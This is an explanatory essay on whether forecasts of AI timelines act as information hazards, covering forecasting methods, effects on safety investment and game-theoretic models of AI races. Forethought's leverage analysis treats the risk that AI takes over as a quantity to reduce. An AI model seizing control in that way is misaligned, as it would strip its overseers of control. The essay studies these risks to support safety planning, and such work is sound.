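# Are forecasts of AI timelines information hazards? Their effects on safety investment and on arms races

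## What timeline forecasts and information hazards are, and how the two came to be linked

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, ideally given as a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year. Researchers in AI safety and AI policy use timelines to decide what to work on first, but investors, AI companies and governments read them too. Some people worry that a forecaster who persuades powerful readers that very capable AI is close may prompt them to rush to build it, or to spend less on making it safe, so that even a correct forecast would do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a risk of this kind, in which true information leads to harm, an "information hazard". Researchers disagree about whether timeline forecasts are information hazards, and about what forecasters should do if they are.

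### What a timeline counts down to

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that two people who quote different dates may have different events in mind. Forecasts are often about transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, prefers narrower milestones. Its "Automated Coder" arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's latest forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about a milestone between the two, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company reaches it when it would rather dismiss every human researcher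 than employ the best human team in the world without any AI.

A short-timeline forecast gives high probability to very capable AI within a few years. That number of years has shrunk, so "short" means little unless the number is given. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) described AI transforming society "in the coming decades" and counted any forecast more than five years ahead as long-term. A ten-year forecast looks short compared with an expectation of decades. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, a little over two years away. By November he and his colleagues all thought it likely in 2027.

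### How forecasters arrive at a date

The oldest method of forecasting AI timelines is to survey experts. Organisers polled the attendees of the Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted twelve major surveys between 2006 and 2020. Surveys are cheap, but most of them concern something like "high-level machine intelligence", for which no measure of progress exists, so nobody can check partway through whether the predictions are on track.

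Trend extrapolation avoids that problem by starting from something measurable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' favourite example is chess. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Extending a line is easy, but it is hard to find an indicator that has enough data and also measures something that matters.

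For AI in general, forecasters rely most on the time horizon, an indicator devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the scale is uneven: a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The easy stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, is well below the horizons of the best current models, so it matters more for interpreting past growth than for predicting the next few increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic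 error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. If growth is steadily exponential, a shift of that size moves a forecast date by about 1.2 doubling times. An objection that is harder to answer is that the tasks are too tidy. According to the November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, data on how OpenAI's own staff use AI show task lengths at 80% success growing much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

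An extrapolation also needs an end point, which forecasting models supply. The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to set how much "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that this method has huge weaknesses, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters therefore choose the horizon by judgement. In the spring, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At his median estimate of a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It was one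 of several reasons his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

The August version of the model added a second way to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The forecasters estimate how long the uplift minus one takes to double (a rise from 1.5 to 2 is one doubling) and extrapolate until the uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. But in November the group inferred from a METR report that AI was already speeding up progress at the developer Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of that much acceleration by November had been below 4% even in the group's most aggressive distribution.

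Finally, scenarios are dated stories about how events might unfold. They are easier to picture than a distribution and harder to score, but they can be scored. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions in their group's scenario, AI 2027, was roughly 65% of the forecast pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

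### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The shortest published forecasts now put automated AI research in the coming year, though forecasters dispute how likely that is. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Forecast dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If time horizons stood at 20 hours, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in two years if they grew tenfold a year, but in more than four if they grew threefold. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance to Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, both assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027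 somewhat below 50%, and warns that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come after 2027. Sceptics doubt the evidence behind the early dates. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and the gap between forecasts built on them and data from real work is widening every month.

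### What counts as an information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The paper catalogues these hazards by how the information travels and what effect it has, but leaves open how serious each kind is and how the harms compare with the benefits. Four of its types fit timeline forecasts, though some fit better than others.

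An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without detailed data. Bostrom's example is that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb is possible makes someone else more likely to try to build one and succeed. A forecast is weaker than a demonstration, but a government that had thought of transformative AI as science fiction could still learn from a good forecast that it can afford to develop the technology.

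Timeline forecasts most closely fit the category of attention hazard, in which the facts are already public and the risk comes from drawing attention to them. Much of what goes into a timeline is public, including benchmark results, company revenue, and the surveys that companies publish about their own staff. The forecaster adds a date and a reason to care about it. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that further discussion of a public idea can do no further harm, so "anyone could have worked this out" is a weak defence of a forecast that many finance ministries had not worked out for themselves.

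Bostrom's other two relevant types concern effects. In a competitiveness hazard (he spells it "competiveness"), a competitor obtains information that makes it stronger and so weakens our position, even if it means no harm. A forecast that persuaded one country to buy AI chips early would be a competitiveness hazard for its rivals. A development hazard arises when progress in a field of knowledge produces capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who the competitors are. Timelines fit this type only indirectly, because a forecast is not a technical advance, though it can speed one up by attracting money or by showing which inputs drive progress. Bostrom admits that the boundary between the two types is vague. Fears about timelines involve both types, since people worry that a particular rival will get ahead and that everyone will get dangerous AI sooner.

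The restriction to true information is harder to apply to forecasts. Bostrom sets aside the harm that falsehoods do, but "a 50% chance before 2029" does not become true or false when 2029 arrives. A forecast can reasonably count as true information if its probabilities are about what the best available evidence supports. An exaggerated forecast that set off a race would then not be an information hazard, even though it would do the same damage as an accurate one. Forecasts can also affect their own accuracy. If people respond to a predicted date by working faster, they make the prediction more likely to come true. Other responses would make a forecast wrong. Lifland and colleagues, for example, publish their dates alongside a call for an industry-wide pause, which would make those dates too early.

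### The experts who put the question on the agenda

Forecasters themselves raised the issue in a study that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in a preprint. The team used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then respond again. They invited 32 people with a background in economics, technological forecasting, AI forecasting or foresight methods, and 15 took part. Participants first listed the questions that research on AI forecasting should prioritise. The facilitators combined the lists, and 12 of the 15 participants then scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

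One item was the question of what information hazards AI forecasts involve and how to decide which forecasting data to guard and which to share. A footnote in the preprint cites Bostrom's 2011 paper for the term. Participants gave the item a mean score of 4.17 for importance, which put it among the top ten. The mean for all questions was 3.83, and the general question of what timelines imply scored 3.68. For feasibility, the item scored 3.99, against a mean of 3.35.

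The topic of information hazards then mostly disappears. The preprint's research suggestions on dissemination are to compare ways of presenting scenarios, review how people misread probabilities and borrow from climate and disaster forecasting. These all concern whether the audience understands, and none addresses whether an audience that understood perfectly might do something dangerous. The section on timelines includes the question of how to formulate them so as to "maximize benefits and minimize harms", but it describes no harms. In the appendix, the team takes the high scores as a sign that participants care about reporting forecasts carefully. Information hazards are also not among the top priorities in the abstract of the journal version, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2021), *Forecasting AI progress*.

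The scores deserve only modest weight. Ten people rated the question's importance and eight its feasibility, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the missing answers and a likely self-selection bias. Most of the 15 participants belonged to a single community, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, the post that announced the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The study is good evidence that forecasters close to AI safety thought the question important and tractable in 2020, but it is not evidence that forecasts do harm. Formal work has since addressed a related question. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for example, models what happens when competitors know more or less about capabilities.

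### The argument in premises

Three more terms are necessary to state the worry exactly. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that go into making AI systems safe and into governing them. A race is competition in which developers or states gain by being first and can gain speed by giving up safety. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The argument then runs:

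1. A credible public forecast that transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years makes investors, AI developers and governments more confident that it will.
2. Actors who gain this confidence put less into safety than they otherwise would.
3. Actors who gain this confidence, and who believe that the first to build transformative AI could win a decisive strategic advantage, start a race or speed one up.
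4. Lower safety investment and faster racing each make serious harm from AI more likely.
5. The forecast is accurate, in the sense that the best available evidence supports its probabilities.
6. Therefore publishing the forecast creates an information hazard.
7. The expected harm is greater than the expected benefit of warning people.
8. Therefore forecasters should withhold the forecast, or publish it in a different form.

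Premises 2 and 3 are separate routes to harm, and either is enough for the argument. Premise 5 is included to satisfy Bostrom's definition; without it, forecasts would be just as dangerous but would not count as information hazards. The step from 6 to 8 depends entirely on premise 7, and Bostrom himself thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it.

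## The argument that short forecasts reduce investment in safety

Premise 2 is that people who become confident that transformative AI is close invest less in safety than they otherwise would. Much safety work takes years to produce results, and a short forecast suggests there may not be enough time for it. This could reduce investment even though people usually take more precautions as a danger gets nearer. A developer might also skimp on safety to beat a rival, but a short forecast could lower safety investment even if there were only one developer.

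### How a forecast could lower safety spending

Safety research that finishes after transformative AI arrives misses most of its purpose, so a forecast that brings the date forward lowers the value of every project that might finish late. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy institute RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concede that many of the research investments and institutional preparations they discuss would not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines. They conclude that decision-makers should start immediately and prioritize whatever they can do quickly, but a funder could as easily conclude that there is no point in starting.

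Institutions change even more slowly. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and portable benefits need years of legislative and administrative work, which has to begin before AI displaces many workers. An official who expects mass displacement in two years may decide that no bill could pass in time. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists other slow investments: outreach to school and college students, support for politicians at the start of their careers, and an AI safety field in China. If these are dropped and AI arrives later than forecast, the world will reach 2035 without the people and organisations they could have produced.

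Fatalists, who believe that nothing can help, stop doing fast work as well as slow work, although a short forecast gives no reason to abandon a project that will probably finish in time. Good evidence of such fatalism is hard to find. Fortune (2024) reported that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo, who had left the company that April, described the departures as people "individually giving up", but the article connected them with OpenAI's turn towards products, not with anyone's timeline. The episode is mainly an example of a safety team shrinking without anyone deciding to cut it.

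Finally, a short forecast makes work on capabilities (making AI more powerful) look more profitable. Forethought notes that investing in today's leading AI companies is most valuable if timelines are short, since over a longer period their valuations could crash in a slump or competitors could overtake them. Staff may move to capabilities work for better pay, and many researchers have skills that suit either kind of work. But capabilities spending can grow without cutting the safety budget. If total investment doubles and safety's share falls by a third, safety still gets a third more money. Some of the profits may even fund safety work. In Forethought's short scenario, the AI safety community is fairly rich because it invested in AI companies, but it cannot spend most of the money effectively in time. Kahn (2025), in *AI industry ‘timelines’ to human-like AGI are getting shorter*, observed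 that laboratories seemed to be paying less attention to safety as timelines shortened, though this does not show which of these routes, if any, was responsible.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a deadline affects research. Suppose a safety programme is worth V if it finishes before transformative AI arrives and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is then V × P(T > d), where T is the number of years until AI arrives and d is the number of years the programme needs. A funder can afford only one of two programmes. The slow one, perhaps a mathematical theory of safe agents, is worth 1 and needs eight years. The fast one, perhaps better monitoring of existing models, is worth 0.4 and needs two. A new forecast then lowers the chance that AI takes more than eight years to arrive from 0.70 to 0.25, and the chance that it takes more than two from 0.95 to 0.80.

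| Programme | Value if in time | Years needed | Expected value before the forecast | Expected value after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Fast | 0.4 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Before the forecast the funder should choose the slow programme, and afterwards the fast one. The value of the best option falls from 0.70 to 0.32, or by about 54%. The slow programme is the better choice whenever P(T > 8) / P(T > 2) is above 0.4. That ratio is the chance that AI takes more than eight years, given that it takes more than two, and the forecast lowers it from 0.74 to 0.31. The median date matters less than how much probability lies between the two finishing dates. A forecast that moved AI from 20 years away to 12, but left the probabilities for the first eight years the same, would not change the funder's choice.

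If the forecast is accurate, it did not cause the 54% drop, because the slow programme was only ever worth 0.25. A funder who had not seen the forecast would have kept paying for that programme, and switching gets the funder 0.32, which is 28% more. If the forecast is wrong and the old probabilities were right, switching does harm, because the funder gives up a programme worth 0.70 for one worth 0.38. That danger is real, but it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. An accurate forecast does harm by this route only if the funder responds by spending less on safety or by choosing badly.

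A short forecast could lead the funder to spend less on safety. If an unrelated cause offers a value of 0.5 for the same money, the funder prefers safety before the forecast, when it is worth 0.70, but not afterwards, when it is worth 0.32. But the forecast may also persuade the funder that AI is more dangerous than it had seemed, perhaps because a sudden transition leaves little time to correct mistakes. If this raises the stakes by a factor of 1.6, the fast programme is worth 0.51 and the money stays in safety. At a factor of 2.2, it is worth as much as the slow programme was before the forecast. At a factor of 3, it is worth 0.96, and a funder whose budget grows with the value on offer will spend more than before.

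A forecast that AI will arrive soon can have the same effect even if it makes AI seem no more dangerous. A minister who cares only about the next eight years would see no value in the slow programme under either forecast. The fast one helps if AI arrives between the second year and the eighth, and the short forecast raises the chance of that from 0.25 to 0.55, so the programme's value rises from 0.10 to 0.22. The forecast thus more than doubles the value of safety work to this minister, although it cuts that value by more than half for a patient funder. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for foundations and others who pay for basic research, and least plausible for governments that rarely look past the next election.

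### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Google DeepMind has explained how the possibility of short timelines affected its choice of safety research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, by which they mean a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are highly uncertain when such a system will exist, but find it plausible that developers will build one by 2030. Their evidence includes published forecasts. They cite surveys in which the date by which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming workers at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. They also cite the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median for transformative AI moved from 2052 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022.

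Shah and colleagues conclude that their approach should be "anytime", meaning that the company could put its mitigations in place quickly whenever they became necessary. They therefore concentrate on methods that fit into the way developers already build models, including training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring them, restricting access to dangerous capabilities, and using AI to help humans judge work that is too hard for them to check alone. They describe a trade-off much like the one in the worked example. Some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are ad hoc and imperfect but will be ready sooner. Their plan leaves out foundational work that could take many years, even though it might make AI safer in the end.

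Even an uncertain forecast can change which safety work a developer puts first. The plausibility of AGI by 2030 was enough to change DeepMind's priorities. This does not by itself reduce total investment in safety, and Shah and colleagues say that slower research is still worth funding. Their examples are agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems behave), the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to verify software. But if every developer reasons as DeepMind does, and philanthropists also decide that time is short, each may endorse the slower work and leave others to fund it.

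One way to avoid this is to run fast and slow projects side by side. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a safer kind of AI called Scientist AI, recommends "anytime preparedness", a programme with projects of different lengths, so that the best results so far are ready whenever they are needed. The short-term project fine-tunes an existing model to act as a guardrail, estimating how much harm an AI system could do by carrying out a user's request. The long-term project is meant to provide much stronger guarantees.

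AI may also speed up the slow work. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety research requires. If AI assistance shortened the worked example's eight-year programme to two years, the programme would be worth 0.80 even after the forecast, more than twice as much as its rival. But a funder should be wary of counting on this, because rapid progress also shortens the period in which such assistance is available. Forethought's short scenario leaves little time to use human-level AI researchers before much more capable systems arrive.

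### The same choice in governance

Short timelines also constrain policy work. *The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025) lists seven developments that together made many AI governance strategies, and probably some technical ones, obsolete. "Updates toward short timelines" comes first, but the list also includes Donald Trump's presidency and the spread of very expensive data centres, so forecasts were only part of the reason for changing course.

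Which safety strategies are workable depends on how many years remain before AGI. If it is five to ten years away, a company already trying to build it will probably get there first. There are few such companies, so it is feasible to win over their researchers and managers one firm at a time. National legislation is less promising because advocates have to shift public opinion before they can begin the slow process of making policy. Recruiters do best to approach senior researchers and unusually motivated young people, who can contribute soon. If AGI is 15 to 20 years away, more companies and some governments are likely to be competing, and China has a better chance of leading. It then makes sense to work with national governments, get to know Chinese researchers, and recruit undergraduates who will do their best work a decade later. Some forecasts are now so short that even parts of the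 five-to-ten-year plan seem too slow.

A short timeline is also an argument for taking more risks. If the field badly needs a new organisation and the only available founders are good but not ideal, a funder who expects AI in 20 years can wait for better ones, but a funder who expects it in five probably should not. People may take too much risk, however, if they treat their median forecast as a deadline. When a forecast is very uncertain, moving the median by two years may change the probability that AI arrives by any given date by only a few percentage points. That is seldom enough to justify a gamble that would do lasting damage if AI came late.

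Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about regulation. The argument that governments should plan for early AI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much can justify almost any amount of precaution. Hasty rules may favour large incumbents over start-ups and discourage useful research, and these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. Sarma and colleagues recommend prioritising what is useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. A short forecast is no reason to cut any of these, though some might not be ready in time.

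### Whether work on short timelines counts for more

Many people in AI safety draw the opposite conclusion from short forecasts. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution should matter more. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a major source of people and money for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If effort on safety grew at that rate, the total over 20 years would be 9 to 42 times the total over five. If each doubling of effort also removed the same amount of risk, an extra hour of work would do 9 to 42 times as much good if AI came in five years rather than 20. Supporters add that the near future is easier to predict, and that people who prepare for early AI can change their plans if it comes late, while people who prepare for late AI will not have time to change theirs if it comes early.

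Forethought accepts that neglect matters but disputes that it settles the question. Its authors compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, and progress then accelerates fast. The world looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI and no major US government investment in safety research.
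- By the end of 2035, the United States probably still leads, but China might. Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI at about the current level, and the acceleration is probably slower.
- By the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had 20 years to build up resources and understanding, but may have less influence over whoever is in front.

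For each date, the paper assesses leverage, the expected impact of a strategy if that scenario comes about. This impact can be of two kinds. Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk that AI seizes control, multiplied by how good the future would be if it did not. Trajectory impact is an improvement in that future, multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids a takeover. The neglectedness argument covers only how much risk a person can remove, so it leaves out how good the future would be without a takeover.

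To estimate the missing half, two of the authors, Mia and Will, each multiplied four probabilities, all on the assumption that AI does not take over. These were the chances that the world avoids an extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, puts people with good enough values in charge, and avoids failures of moral reflection and bargaining. For 2027 and 2035, Mia's results were 0.21 and 0.27, and Will's were 0.044 and 0.068. They disagree almost fivefold about how good the future is likely to be, but both rate it higher if automation comes in 2035, by 29% and 54% respectively. Early dates do worse mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power. The 2045 scenario also does worse than 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments have more influence. (Mia's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, so the gap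 there is somewhat smaller than reported.)

By these figures, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly do this. Funders may not be able to, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to start organisations or train people. With more time, they can also let their resources grow. At 10–25% a year, money and staff would multiply between two- and sixfold from 2027 to 2035. Growth also weakens the neglectedness argument, since anyone whose resources grow as fast as the field keeps roughly the same share of the total effort.

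For work on trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively favours dates around 2045, when it expects a takeover to be less likely. It also argues that some work for later dates has to start early to be useful at all.

The authors call the note rough and say they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario highest if they had made their estimates on a different day. Their conceptual point is more reliable than their numbers. A funder also has to weight the leverage in each scenario by that scenario's probability, which is what a forecast changes. If a funder can do 1.5 times as much good in the 2035 scenario but comes to think 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, 2027 should get priority. The funder may still spend less because too few projects can use the money in time, but that limit doesn't apply to a researcher who can start immediately.

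## The argument that short forecasts feed a race for decisive advantage

A developer with a rival has a further reason to neglect safety, because it may lose the race if it spends time on precautions. Premise 3 is that a short forecast would start or speed up a race among people who think the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Much of the case for this premise comes from game theory, which works out what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions. The models make it clear why a race could end in disaster, but they are less useful for judging whether a forecast would cause a race, because few of them include a date.

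### How a close rival limits safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later researchers have extended. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds AI safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, roughly as a government might if it expected the winner to dominate it.

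Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It has two options:

- Overtake, with safety just under s − Δ. The expected payoff is almost s − Δ.
- Let the leader win. The expected payoff is s(1 − e).

The follower does better by overtaking when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing its place, so it chooses Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. The leader wins in both cases, but it keeps its safety low because it knows that taking any more care would lead the follower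 to overtake.

The model leaves out precautions that also improve a product, because each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. The effect of this trade-off depends on μ, the top of the range from which the model randomly draws each team's capability. The risk is low when μ is large, because capability then matters much more than recklessness. If μ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions.

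Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows anyone's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every capability. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
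| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When all capabilities are public, the danger rises because the average gap between the best two teams is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so going from two teams to five halves the lead that the winner can use for safety. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

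Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own strength, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome and so cut fewer. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. Revealing rivals' capabilities as well can make the race slightly safer at low enmity, but at full enmity with two teams and μ = 3 it doubles the risk, from 15% to 30%. In the table, knowing about rivals changes the risk by only a few percentage points, far less than adding three teams does.

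In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the complete ignorance in the table's first column, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. A forecasting model that ties progress to computing power removes some of that ignorance, since a company with a lot of computing power can work out that it is a strong contender. Moving from the first column to the second doubles the risk for two bitter rivals. But the leading developers can probably learn most of this from their own training runs, so the warning applies mainly to governments and companies that have not yet joined the race.

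### How decisive a small lead is

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state that gives up some safety gets a bigger increase in its chance of winning.

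The effect of public knowledge about capabilities depends on how decisive the race is. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are nearly level, in which case both cut safety sharply. When decisiveness and enmity are high, the second effect is stronger and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, but public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is lower. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at m = 6. Two states that know they are level gain a lot from cutting safety in a very decisive race, but this gain shrinks quickly as luck matters more, so both become more careful. States that do not know how close their rival is change their behaviour less. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge.

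The loser of a race can also do damage, because developers test and release many systems before the race is over. In one version of the model, the loser's precautions also count towards overall safety. Each state then gains less from its own precautions, because safety depends partly on its rival's. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose 55% as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless they would have chosen total safety in that case.

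Nobody knows the value of m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure. They suggest that states that expect rapid progress, or feel certain about the key technical parameters, probably also believe that m is large. Their example is the atomic bomb, on which the United States spent far more once it became confident that a bomb was feasible. If they are right, a confident short forecast could make a race more dangerous without revealing anything about a rival. But they are guessing that these beliefs go together, and the link does not follow from their model. A forecast can also be short but very uncertain, and a government that reads "perhaps three years, perhaps fifteen" has little reason to think that a bit more effort would decide the race.

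### When the length of the race matters

One model, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), does make the length of the race a parameter. A developer needs W rounds of work to win a prize B, and can earn up to b in each round from selling products. Safe developers pay an extra cost every round. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and work f times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A third type starts out safe and then copies whatever its opponent last did. The model simulates 100 developers, who tend to imitate whichever strategy is earning the most.

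In a short race, the prize matters more than the earnings along the way. With B = 10,000 and b = 4, the prize is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds, but only 0.01 per round in a race of a million. When p = 0.6, unsafe developers take over the population in short races, while safe and conditionally safe developers take over in long ones. Shortening the race can therefore make an industry unsafe even if no developer learns anything about another's capability. This is the most direct support for premise 3 among the formal results.

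In a short race, unsafe development spreads against the developers' shared interest only when the risk of a setback, p, falls within a certain range. Earnings along the way are negligible, so when two safe developers meet, each averages B/(2W) per round, and when two unsafe ones meet, each averages (1 − p)fB/(2W). Both therefore do better with safety when p > 1 − 1/f. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, so safety spreads by imitation only when p > 1 − 1/(3f). If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe. The upper threshold rises with more developers, because at least one is more likely to be unsafe.

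Below the lower threshold, Han and colleagues think regulation would do more harm than good, but they count only the developers' own gains and losses. They find that sharing the setback among the competitors does not change the results for short races, but if the setback also harmed the public, safety would be worth having at lower values of p.

Han and colleagues also conclude that the exact date matters much less than whether the race is short or long. Halving W from 200 to 100 changes little if the prize is already much larger than the earnings along the way. By this reasoning, a forecast that moves transformative AI from decades away to five years away could change behaviour a lot, but moving it from five years to three might hardly matter. Higher earnings from existing products have the opposite effect to a shorter race because they make the final prize less important.

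However, W is the real length of the race, and the simulated developers hold no beliefs about it but copy what has worked. A forecast changes only what people believe about W. Han and colleagues acknowledge that talk of how close AGI is might strongly influence the race, but leave this for future work. The abstract of the journal version of *To Regulate or Not* makes a slightly stronger claim, that belief in a race can make it real.

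### Why a bigger disaster may not deter anyone

One might expect that a sufficiently terrible risk would make everyone slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not do so if all the competitors would suffer equally. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I, and with probability π it gets a well-behaved AGI worth V. With probability 1 − π the AGI causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

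- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV > I, however large D is. Yet the leader expects to lose overall if πV is less than I + (1 − π)D. Players therefore deploy AGI at an expected loss when

I < πV < I + (1 − π)D.

In words, the expected prize exceeds the cost of deployment, but not the sum of that cost and the expected loss from catastrophe. Tan calls this range of values the "suicide region". If I = 1, V = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 20, the leader expects −6 and the follower −10, so each would rather lead. A larger loss from catastrophe widens the range.

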